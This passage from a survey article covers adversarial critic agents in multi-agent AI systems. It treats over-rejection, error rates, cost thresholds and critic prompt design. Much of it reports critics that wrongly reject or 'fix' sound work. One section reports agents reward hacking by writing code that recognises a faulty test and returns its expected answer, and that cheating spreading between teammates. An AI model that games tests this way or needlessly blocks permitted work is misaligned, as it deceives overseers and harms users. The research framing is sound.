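# Adversarial critic agents and over-rejection in multi-agent AI systems

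## What a critic agent does and the two ways it errs

A critic agent is an AI agent that looks for defects in the work of another agent, called the producer. The work may be code, a plan, a proof or prose. Developers pair the two to catch mistakes before the work reaches a user or the next agent, and they often let the critic block the work. A critic can err by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work. Over-rejection occurs when it rejects so much good work that the harm outweighs the benefit of its extra strictness.

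*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the cycle with a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. The producer's first version starts from zero and loops through the numbers, adding each one. The critic objects that this brute-force approach is slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2. The producer rewrites the function to use the formula, and the critic reviews the new version. If it has no further objection, the cycle ends. The second review is useful because the two versions can give different results when N is negative. For N = −3, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3, so the revision is a clean improvement only if nobody will ever pass in a negative number.

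Besides a producer and a critic, such a system needs a person or program to decide what happens after each verdict, and a rule for when to stop the loop of revising and judging. In Self-Refine, one model is both producer and critic, and the loop ends when the model signals that the work is good enough or after four rounds. Jules, Google's coding agent, has a critic that flags problems in a finished patch and leaves Jules to fix them. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a loop that runs until the critic has nothing left to flag. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, allowed one revision after a rejection, and the producer could return its old answer unchanged, so in practice it decided the final answer. A blocking objection stops the work until somebody resolves it, while an advisory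 remark is recorded or sent back to the producer without stopping the work.

In reinforcement learning, a "critic" is a learned function that estimates how much reward an agent can expect, and the training procedure uses this estimate to adjust the agent's parameters. A critic agent, by contrast, returns a verdict with reasons and doesn't change any agent's parameters. Korevec and colleagues explain that its feedback changes only the current state of the work and the next steps.

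### Why developers add critics

Models tend to judge their own work too generously. In a 2026 description of a harness (the code that runs a model and gives it roles and tools) for building whole applications, an Anthropic engineer reported that agents confidently praised output that a person could see was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also generous at first, but tuning it to be sceptical proved far easier than making the producer critical of its own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) documents agents announcing that they have finished a task when the state of the system shows they have not. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the rate of such false success was 44–52% in ordinary settings and 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions. More environments with independent verification would have to show the same result before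 the lower rate could be attributed to the verification.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured the leniency directly. They used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a unit test, and counted how often a model marked a failed criterion as satisfied. Models could be over 50% more likely to do this when the output was their own. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about twenty times more likely to do so, but it was also the most accurate judge there, at 97%, so it probably made this error rarely on output that wasn't its own.

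Researchers disagree about how general the bias is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that earlier measurements mixed bias with quality, because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little of it when models revised text against instructions that a program can verify. Tanveer found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was instead too harsh when it reviewed its own solutions to olympiad problems, rejecting 18 of the 52 correct ones. A reviewer from a different family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected one of the same 52. So a separate critic may help even when a model doesn't favor its own work, because the critic's rejections may be more accurate.

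The other reason for adding a critic is that checking can be easier than producing. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using the logic problem 3-SAT as an example. The producer has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula, while the critic only has to point to one clause that the proposed values leave unsatisfied, which anyone can quickly confirm. Most work is harder to check. A critic has to examine all of a long program before approving it, and has to put the fault into words for a rejection to be useful. Saunders and colleagues tested the ability to put faults into words by comparing how well a model picked the better of two answers with how well its written critiques identified the better one. On summaries the critiques did worse, and the gap did not close in larger models. They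 concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge about flaws that they do not articulate.

### Where the idea came from

Many AI systems have the critic both raise objections and decide the case, so a slight objection is enough to stop the work. The Catholic Church separated these jobs when it considered candidates for sainthood. According to Burtsell (1907), in *Advocatus Diaboli*, Sixtus V established the office of Promoter of the Faith in 1587, and people soon called its holder the devil's advocate. He had to write out every possible argument against making a candidate a saint, "even at times seemingly slight". This was tolerable because the advocate did not decide the case. John Paul II (1983) changed the office in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*. The Promoter now chairs the meeting of theologians and votes there, and attends the cardinals' meeting without a vote, but the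 Pope alone decides.

Machine learning adopted the adversarial pattern in generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, makes images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Anthropic's harness borrowed its split between generator and evaluator from this design. During training, the discriminator also sees real images and is penalized for rejecting them. Systems that borrow the design often omit this penalty, as when a critic agent is told only to find defects.

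Language models began to write criticism in earnest in 2022, when Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries. One model criticised a summary that set a story in a medieval kingdom for not mentioning that the setting was a video game. With the models' critiques, human evaluators found about 50% more flaws, though some of these were trivial. The critique task "forced" the model to criticise even a perfect answer, and separate scores estimated whether the answer had a flaw and whether the critique was good. The team also warned that a misleading critique of good work may look just like a good critique of poor work. OpenAI's later CriticGPT, a model for finding bugs in code, had the same problem.

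Two methods from 2023 needed no human in the loop and no extra training. Self-Refine used one model with three prompts, for drafting, feedback and revision. With GPT-4, human preference for its dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. In mathematics it gained almost nothing, because ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) split the work among an actor, an evaluator and a model that wrote down lessons from each failure. For programming, the evaluation came from unit tests that the system wrote itself. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, rose from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80% to 77% because the tests were less reliable. Of the programs that passed them, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

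### The two errors and their names

Work is either sound or defective, and the critic either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports counts for all four. A verifier judged 229 attempts at retail tasks after the agent had finished, and a ground-truth check determined which attempts were correct.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
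| Sound work (92) | Correct acceptance: 76 | False rejection: 16 |
| Defective work (137) | False acceptance: 54 | Correct rejection: 83 |

A critic makes a false rejection when it rejects sound work and a false acceptance when it passes defective work. The false rejection rate is the share of sound work that the critic rejects, here 16 of 92, or 17%. The catch rate is the share of defective work that it rejects, here 83 of 137, or 61%. One rate can change without the other. On airline tasks, the verifier had the same catch rate, 25 of 41, but rejected 7 of 17 sound attempts, or 41%. Seventeen attempts is a small sample, but the catch rate alone would have shown no difference between the two domains.

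The false-rejection rate is also easy to confuse with the share of rejections that are wrong. In the retail tasks, 16 of 99 rejections were wrong, which is close to the 17% false-rejection rate, but the match depends on how much of the incoming work was defective. If the same critic, with the same two rates, reviewed 1,000 pieces from a better producer whose work was defective only one time in ten, it would reject about 61 defective pieces and 157 sound ones. The critic would be no worse than before, but 72% of its rejections would be wrong because fewer of the pieces were defective.

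Measuring a critic's false-rejection rate requires a known-good set, which is work that someone has confirmed is sound without using the critic. In Tanveer's experiment, this set was the 52 answers that matched the reference exactly. The measurement also requires a rule for abstentions, the cases where the critic crashes or cannot decide and so gives no judgment. A provider's rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews in that experiment, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances, so the reviewer's catch rate of 56% is a lower bound. A fail-closed rule, which treats an error or a missing answer as a refusal, would have counted them as rejections, including any reviews of correct answers.

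Papers in this literature give the same error opposite names. Shinn and colleagues treat a pass as the positive result, so they call a correct program that fails its tests a "false negative". Pombal and colleagues follow the same convention and call a wrongly passed criterion a false positive. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a system for attacking open mathematical problems, also uses "false positive" for a wrong proof that its critic accepts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, treat a rejection as the positive result, so they call sound work that a model rejects a "false alarm", the usual term in detection theory for a false positive.

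Chen and colleagues chose that convention because it lets them separate two reasons why a critic might reject more. It may have become better at telling good work from bad, or merely more suspicious. Signal detection theory measures the first as sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the second as the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the catch rate, F is the false-rejection rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A more negative c means a greater readiness to reject. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which came with a detailed account of the steps that supposedly led to them. Adding the account raised the false-rejection rate from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity rose only slightly, from 2.42 to 2.66, while the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The models had become more suspicious, but they already caught about 99% of the errors, so there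 were almost none left to catch.

Shinn and colleagues had a reasonable case for preferring false rejections to false acceptances. An agent that fails a bad test can still notice the test is at fault and keep its code, whereas a wrong pass ends the loop and sends out a broken program. But this holds only if the producer keeps correct work when it is wrongly rejected. Otherwise a false rejection can make sound work defective, not just delay it. In Tanveer's self-review condition, the producer ignored 15 of the 18 false rejections and kept its correct answers, but it complied with the other three, and all three answers became wrong. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 recent models work in a verified correct state, then falsely accused them of an error in terms they could not check locally. The accusations led to damage in up to 60.06% of runs.

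### What a false rejection looks like

False rejections take at least three forms. When reviewing the function that adds the numbers from 1 to N, a critic might say that the code is not robust enough, insist that the variable `res` be called `total`, or claim that the loop stops one number short. The last claim is false, because the loop uses Python's `range(n+1)`, which includes n. If the producer believed the claim and extended the loop, the function would return 10 for N = 3 instead of 6.

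A vague complaint names no defect, so the producer can neither fix anything nor refute it. A planning critic makes this kind of complaint when it blocks a plan for lack of thoroughness. Even empty complaints can do harm. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) built a "hypercritical" judge that finds fault with every answer, in its simplest version by using stock phrases such as "This answer doesn't seem correct." After one round of this criticism, GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 96.5% to 76.0%, even though its instructions were to revise only when the criticism warranted it. The accuracy of the reasoning model o4-mini fell from 98% to 93%.

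A similar objection is that nobody has proved the work right. Chen and colleagues sorted the stated reasons for 934 false rejections. When each piece of evidence was labeled with the restaurant it described, the critic in roughly half of the remaining false rejections treated a requirement as failed because no review confirmed it. With this objection, the critic at least identifies the requirement in question, so somebody can check it.

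Matters of taste are harder to classify because the same objection can point to a defect in one task and a preference in another. The complaint that the summing loop is slow was fair in Self-Refine, where the task was to make code faster. If the task had only required a correct sum over small numbers, blocking the function for its speed would have been a false rejection. One sample objection from Jules's critic is that an algorithm gives the correct result with needless O(n²) complexity (its running time grows with the square of the input size). Whether that is a defect also depends on the task. A developer can also turn a preference into a requirement by writing it into the critic's criteria. Anthropic's evaluator, for example, failed web designs for purple gradients over white cards because its criteria required it to.

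A precise but false claim is probably the most dangerous of the three, because it looks like what a good critic should produce. In one of Tanveer's examples, the producer had correctly counted 17 circles through sets of points in a triangle. The reviewer cited the nine-point circle, a real theorem, to argue that the number must be smaller, and the producer changed its answer to 7. Ming and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect with a judge that cited invented studies and statistics. Under that judge, Qwen-2.5-32B's score on ARC-Challenge fell from 89.6% to 68.0%, compared with a drop of about 6 points under the stock phrases.

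A critic's reported confidence may not indicate when it is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, qwen3-next-80b rejected more sound work than any other model, yet its reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma-3-27b's confidence was more useful because it was about 16 points lower when the model was wrong.

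## Deciding whether a critic is worth its errors

A critic can be right most of the time and still do more harm than good. It can also be wrong in most of its rejections and still be worth having. Which of these happens depends largely on what the two errors cost. Let q be the probability that a piece of work is defective, C_a the cost of a false acceptance and C_r the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the work costs q·C_a on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − q)·C_r. Rejecting is cheaper when q·C_a > (1 − q)·C_r, which rearranges to

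q > C_r/(C_a + C_r).

Suppose that letting a bug through leads to nine hours of repairs and rejecting a good patch leads to one hour of needless rework. The critic should reject a patch if its chance of containing a bug is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. At a 20% chance, accepting the patch adds an average of 1.8 hours of work and rejecting it adds 0.8, so the critic should reject it even though it is probably fine. At a 5% chance, accepting adds 0.45 hours and rejecting adds 0.95, so the critic should accept it.

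The same critic can be too strict for one job and too lenient for another, because the threshold for a given patch depends on what happens after the critic reviews it. If a person will also review the code, a missed bug will probably waste less than nine hours, and the critic can let more through. If the patch will run immediately on a live database, the critic should reject it on much weaker suspicion.

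### The cost of reading a criticism

This threshold leaves out the time somebody spends reading the criticism and checking it. OpenAI had to count that time when it built a code reviewer for Codex, its coding agent, because developers read the reviewer's comments and decide what to do about them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the value of a comment as

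P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and C_saved is what the developer saves by learning of the problem. C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, which applies whether or not the comment is right. In the last term, P(incorrect) is the probability that the comment is wrong, and C_false alarm is the damage a wrong comment does, for instance when a developer "fixes" code that worked.

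The comment is worth making when P(correct) exceeds (C_verification + C_false alarm)/(C_saved + C_false alarm). If checking were free, this would be the same threshold as before. Say catching a bug saves 60 minutes, a false alarm wastes 20 and checking takes 10. A comment would need a 25% chance of being right if checking were free, but the checking time raises that to 37.5%. Some comments aren't worth making even when they are certainly right, because checking them takes more time than catching the problem saves. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

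They accepted somewhat more missed bugs to get fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers will bypass a noisy reviewer, however many bugs it caught in testing. In use, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, or 46% for changes written entirely by Codex. These figures measure how often people acted, not whether the comments were right, since an author may ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one. But if about half the comments were right, the average comment would be worthwhile only if a real bug did more harm than a false alarm plus the work of checking two comments.

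Trębacz and colleagues accept far more false alarms from the automated checks they use while training a model to write code. Their priority there is to catch as many mistakes as possible, and the checks can use extra information about the task, so they don't depend on guesses about what a developer wanted. Developers also don't have to read each objection, so that effort drops out of the formula.

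### How much of the work is defective

Both rules need a probability for each piece of work, and a critic's stated confidence may be useless for this, as it was for one of the models that judged restaurant recommendations. A developer can still decide whether to use such a critic if they know its average error rates and how much of the incoming work is defective.

If a critic with a 90% catch rate and a 15% false-rejection rate reviews 100 items, 10 of them defective, it rejects an average of 9 defective items and 13.5 sound ones, so 60% of its rejections are wrong. Cutting the false-rejection rate to 5% would reduce the wrong rejections to 4.5, or a third of all rejections. Raising the catch rate to 100% instead would add one correct rejection and leave the 13.5 wrong ones unchanged.

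A critic can be worth using even if most of its rejections are wrong. In the patch example, the 9 correct rejections save 81 hours and the 13.5 wrong ones waste 13.5 hours, so the critic is well worth using. If wrongly accepting a patch and wrongly rejecting one did equal harm, the critic would prevent 9 units of harm and cause 13.5, and the developer would do better to accept every patch. With a 5% false-rejection rate, the critic would be worth using even if the two errors were equally harmful.

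To detect over-rejection, a developer should often compare the critic with a milder one instead of with none. Suppose a milder version catches 80% of defects and wrongly rejects 5% of sound work. For every hundred items reviewed, the strict version catches one more defective item and rejects nine more sound ones. If a missed bug wastes nine hours and a false rejection wastes one, the two versions perform equally well. If a missed bug wastes less than nine hours, the strict version over-rejects, even though it is still better than no critic.

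An average false-rejection rate can also hide how the errors are distributed across tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check the work of agents. Some of these programs rejected every attempt at their task, including good ones, and they accounted for 88–96% of each model's false rejections. A 15% average could therefore mean that every task has a small risk of a wrong rejection, or that about one task in seven is impossible to pass. In the second case, neither a better producer nor another round of revision will help, and someone has to repair or remove the checker for those tasks.

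### What one round of revision does

So far we have treated the loss from a rejection as fixed, but in a revision loop it depends on what the producer does next. Let p be the share of work that is sound before review, f the false-rejection rate, and c the catch rate. Let d be the chance that revision breaks a sound piece after a false rejection, and r the chance that revision repairs a defective piece after a correct rejection.

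The critic rejects a share p·f of all the work wrongly, and revision breaks a fraction d of that. It rejects a share (1 − p)·c correctly, and revision repairs a fraction r of that. Everything else stays as it was, so one round changes the share of sound work by

(1 − p)·c·r − p·f·d.

With f = 0.15, d = 0.3, c = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the results per 100 items are as follows.

| Sound before review | Repaired | Broken | Net change |
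|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.50 | 2.25 | +20.25 |
| 90 | 4.50 | 4.05 | +0.45 |
| 95 | 2.25 | 4.28 | −2.03 |

The rows differ only in the quality of the first drafts. The critic and the producer's skill at revising stay the same. The critic breaks even when p/(1 − p) equals c·r/(f·d), which is 10 here, so it starts to do harm once about 91% of first drafts are sound. Reducing f to 0.05 raises that point to about 97%. A developer who upgrades the producer but not the critic can therefore turn a useful critic into a harmful one.

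Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, reached the same result using a correction rate (c·r here) and a corruption rate (f·d). When 75% of answers start out right, the correction rate must be three times the corruption rate to break even. At 95%, it must be nineteen times as high, and since the correction rate cannot exceed 100%, a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5%, guarantees a loss.

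A high catch rate also achieves little if the producer can't use the criticism. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applies the same accounting to factual claims about chemistry. If a critic flags a wrong claim without supplying the right value, r is only the chance that the producer gets it right on another try. This chance is close to zero for an obscure fact the producer never learned, so catching more of these errors barely improves accuracy.

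The formula treats breaking a correct answer as no worse than failing to fix a wrong one, and it ignores the extra computation. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives a version that puts a weight on broken answers and subtracts a penalty for computation. Where users already rely on the first draft, that weight should probably be well above one.

### Critics that helped and critics that harmed

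Tanveer's olympiad experiment recorded what happened after every rejection, so it provides every quantity in the formula. The producer solved 52 of 100 problems. When the same model reviewed the answers, it caught 41 of the 48 wrong ones, and revision repaired 9 of those but broke 3 correct answers, for a gain of 6 points. A reviewer from another model family caught only 27 wrong answers, but revision repaired 12 and broke none. Its 12-point gain was statistically significant and the 6-point gain was not, but the experiment was too small to show that either reviewer was better.

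The self-reviewer's rates would be much less useful with a stronger producer. If they stayed the same, the critic would have no net effect on accuracy when about 76% of first answers were right, and at 90% it would lower accuracy by about 3 points. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three broken answers. It also assumes that the producer ignores most of the false rejections, as it did in the experiment. Tanveer calculates that if it had obeyed them all, accuracy would have fallen below its initial 52%. Review also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) used per problem, from about 670 without a critic to 2,200 with self-review and 3,500 with the outside reviewer. A third, much weaker reviewer doubled the token count without changing any answers.

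Zhang's data show the effect of starting accuracy over a wider range. Each model reconsidered all of its own answers without a separate critic, which is equivalent to setting c and f to 1 in the formula. Two Llama models each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one, tested on school mathematics problems, changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones but still gained 25.5 points because its starting accuracy was only about 17%. The larger one, tested on yes-or-no reading questions, changed only 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones but lost 1.1 points because its starting accuracy was 89%. Reconsidering lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions and 10 of 28 on the mathematics problems.

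Some apparent repairs and breakages occur only because the grading program can read one version of an answer and not the other. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, found that a model's first response often contained no readable answer, for example because the model had run out of space. If the second response was readable, the grader recorded a repair. If only the first was readable, it recorded damage. Where unreadable answers were common, these errors had a larger effect than real changes to the answer. A developer who estimates r and d should therefore first check that the grader can read both versions.

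*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) describes planning and reasoning experiments in which false rejections ruined a system. The experiments used a GPT-4 model from June 2023, so the results are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the mechanism is still instructive. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then used a separate prompt to judge it and explain any error. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with access to all the earlier attempts and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds.

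The experiment used 100 problems in each of four domains. In Game of 24, the task is to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, it is to color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it is to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the actions and properties renamed to disguise it. A program could check every solution exactly. In one version of the experiment, this program replaced GPT-4 as the judge, and the only feedback GPT-4 received was whether the answer was wrong.

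| Domain | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Program as judge | Valid solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% |

The false-rejection rates come from separate, larger sets of proposed solutions. Self-critique lowered accuracy in three domains, by only two problems in Game of 24 and four in Mystery Blocksworld, but accuracy collapsed in graph coloring. Just 16% of first attempts there were valid, so by the one-round formula almost any competent critic would be worth using. But GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colorings, citing connections that weren't in the network. The system kept discarding valid colorings and then ran out of rounds on worse answers. Self-critique helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected the smallest share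 of valid solutions.

GPT-4 rejected some correct expressions even after calculating their value correctly. Of the expressions that equal 24, it calculated the value as 24 for 81.6% but accepted only 79.1%.

Stechly and colleagues also tried giving no criticism, and asked the same question up to 15 times until the program accepted an answer. This solved 40% of the graph coloring problems and 68% of the Blocksworld problems, so a developer with a reliable automatic check may gain more from extra attempts than from a critic. In Blocksworld, the model solved 87% of problems when told the first error and 60% when told only that the plan was wrong, which doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that the content of the feedback made little difference.

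Later models did much better as their own critics. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop at Google DeepMind with models from October 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy in Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% with a vote among five critiques of each plan. A perfect checker would have brought it to 91.5%. In their error analysis, false rejections were very rare, and the usual mistake was to accept a bad plan. The gain depended on the wording of the critique prompt. On problems with up to seven blocks, a prompt that explained how to verify each action raised accuracy from about 56% to 80%, while a general request to evaluate the plan carefully raised it only to 57.5%.

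Evidence from products is thinner. In January 2026 Google added a planning critic to Jules, separate from the critic that reviews its finished patches. Before Jules writes any code, the planning critic reviews plans that will go ahead without human approval. According to Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026), it reduced task failure rates by 9.5% and added a little time to planning. If the reduction is relative, a 20% failure rate would fall to 18.1%, about two fewer failures per hundred tasks. Google did not state the original failure rate, how it made the comparison or how often the critic rejected good plans. The result suggests that the critic prevented more failures than it caused, since a good plan that it ruined would normally count as a failure. But a good plan that Jules needlessly rewrote and then completed would count as a success, so the figure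 doesn't reflect that wasted work.

### The cost of leniency

Many critics instead accept too many wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) covers models that check their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A developer using a critic like this should usually accept some more false rejections to catch more wrong answers.

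A false acceptance can also do harm well beyond the one defective piece of work if other agents learn from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer. Agents could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that recognized the test and returned that wrong answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so it accepted the cheats and rejected the correct solutions.

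Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, while 32% of those whose first record had been empty cheated on the new problem.

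Copying on this scale changes the rejection threshold. Suppose a false rejection does as much harm as one bad program. If an accepted defect leads to no others, the critic should reject when the chance of a defect is above 50%. If each accepted defect leads to nine more, C_a is ten times as large and the threshold drops to 9%. A critic that looks much too strict when judged on one piece at a time may therefore be about right for a team that shares its work.

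A strict reviewer was not enough to stop the copying, however. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated anyway. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Objections also worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterwards. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record already marked as accepted. This is a good reason to let a critic block work instead of only commenting on it later.

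False rejections also encouraged cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates whose correct code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. An accepted cheat had a larger effect, but this one is easy to overlook and still raises C_r, because some producers will look for another way to pass if honest work keeps failing.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Most of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. In all 84 trials where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. In a team of agents that behaved this way, the harm from a false acceptance would be much closer to that of a single bad program.

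## Wording the critic's instructions

The easiest way to change a critic's errors is to rewrite its prompt. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) describes tests of two models that looked for signs of poor design in code, such as overlong functions. Changing only the prompt's wording changed between 40% and 72% of their verdicts. When the prompt claimed that the code had already passed an automatic check, the models reported almost no problems. Making a critic milder is therefore easy, but it is much harder to make it reject sound work less often while still catching defects.

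### What published prompts demand

The BMAD method is a published set of workflows for building software with AI agents. Its adversarial review instructs the reviewer to be cynical and to find problems. A reviewer that finds none must look again or explain why nothing is wrong. This rule is meant to keep reviewers from skimming the work and approving it. In the method's own example, an ordinary review approves a login system as reasonable, while the adversarial review lists eight issues, including no limit on password attempts.

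BMad also warns that a reviewer with these instructions "will find problems - even when they don't actually exist". Its examples include a complaint about missing error handling that another part of the program already provides, and a demand to rename the variable `usr` to `user`. It predicts that a third round of review will produce mostly false alarms and trivia, and recommends stopping after one or two. BMad relies on a person to dismiss the bad findings, so the rule becomes much more dangerous if a developer copies it into an automatic loop where the producer acts on every finding.

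*adversarial-review*, a published skill (a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task), requires the critic to find at least three specific issues. A critic that finds fewer must search again, for instance by considering extreme inputs, heavy load or users who behave unexpectedly. Unlike BMad's reviewer, it cannot pass clean work by explaining why it is clean.

The critic in this review reports at least three issues in every piece of work, so their presence alone is not evidence of a defect. If any issue could block the work, the critic would have a catch rate of 100% and a false-rejection rate of 100%. The skill also grades issues from critical to low, so a developer could let only the serious ones block the work. The quota would then do little harm if the critic filled it with trivial issues and labeled them as trivial, but a lot of harm if it exaggerated their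 severity to make them look worth reporting. BMad lists inflated severity among the common mistakes.

Other prompts let the critic report that it found nothing. In one published prompt for a critic of plans and code, the developers forbid the critic to invent problems and tell it to say plainly when there are none. They also tell it that a false approval is 10 to 100 times as harmful as a false rejection. By the threshold rule, a critic that believes this should block work once the chance of a defect reaches 9% if the ratio is 10, or 1% if it is 100. At a 5% chance, the critic has probably found nothing definite, so the ban on invented problems suggests it should approve the work, even though a ratio of 100 implies it should reject it.

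The same developers tell the critic that plans go through an average of seven rejections before they are ready. If each plan passes on its eighth review, seven in eight reviews end in rejection. A critic that took that share as the chance of a defect would start at 87.5% before reading the plan. To get below 9%, it would need evidence that favored soundness by more than 70 to 1. The average also doesn't show how many of the seven rejections were right, so it may partly reflect earlier over-rejection.

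A shorter published prompt for a plan critic also forbids invented problems but gives no cost ratio. The critic approves a plan if the agents carrying it out could proceed without guessing, and otherwise rejects it with concrete fixes. This wording is probably safer because it gives the critic a question to answer about the plan and no general reason to suspect it.

A developer can also let the critic abstain. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models this option when they reviewed circuit designs in Verilog, a hardware description language. The benchmark has 114 pairs of designs, one correct and one buggy, and each model judged all 228 designs one at a time. Some models rejected more than half of the correct designs, but none abstained under the standard prompt. Of the 2,736 judgments, one was unreadable and the rest were definite verdicts. Allowing a critic to abstain may therefore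 have very little effect by itself.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Developers often ask a critic to explain its objections and propose a repair, hoping this will make it more careful. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that critics given these extra tasks rejected far more correct code. The study used 737 problems from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a collection of short algorithms with known bugs. Each problem came with a correct program and a buggy one, so Jin and Chen could measure how often critics rejected correct code and how often they accepted buggy code. The critics saw the written requirement and one program, which they could not run.

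Five models reviewed the programs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. Each used three prompts, all of which gave it the role of a senior engineer. With the first, the model only answered yes or no on whether the code met the requirement. With the second, it also gave a short explanation. With the third, it answered yes or no, explained any "no" by pointing to particular lines or behavior, and then supplied a corrected program.

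Averaged over models and benchmarks, the false-rejection rate was 41.9% when models were asked for a verdict alone, 51.0% when they were also asked for an explanation, and 60.7% when they were asked for an explanation and a fix. False acceptance fell from 11.5% with the verdict-only prompt to 7.9% with the prompt that included a fix. Asking for both an explanation and a fix raised false rejection for every model on every benchmark, but asking for only an explanation with the verdict lowered it in 6 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, including all three for Mistral.

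GPT-4o's extra strictness on HumanEval caught few additional bugs. When asked only for a verdict, it accepted 4 of the 164 buggy programs and rejected 43 of the 164 correct ones. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones, so it caught 4 more bugs and wrongly rejected 77 more programs. Half of the programs in this test were buggy. If only one in ten were, as may be the case with a good producer, each extra bug caught would come with about 173 extra false rejections.

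A request for a fix may affect the verdict that comes before it, because the model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything and the request may suggest that there is something to fix. Jin and Chen did not test this directly, but they found signs that some of GPT-4o's rejections were poorly supported. They had a model check whether each explanation supported its verdict, and it found 61 contradictions for GPT-4o. In 93% of these, GPT-4o had rejected the program and then described it as meeting the requirement.

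### What the label audit changed

If a program labeled "correct" contains a bug and a critic notices it, the scoring counts the catch as a false rejection. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models from six vendors, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked the labels.

The MBPP tests sat inside a function that the released verification code never called, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions (the lines that compare a program's output with the expected answer), every buggy program failed, as did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct ones. The 533 MBPP problems were 91 distinct problems repeated with different bugs, so one bad label could count against a critic many times. Eight faulty "correct" programs appeared in 46 of the pairs.

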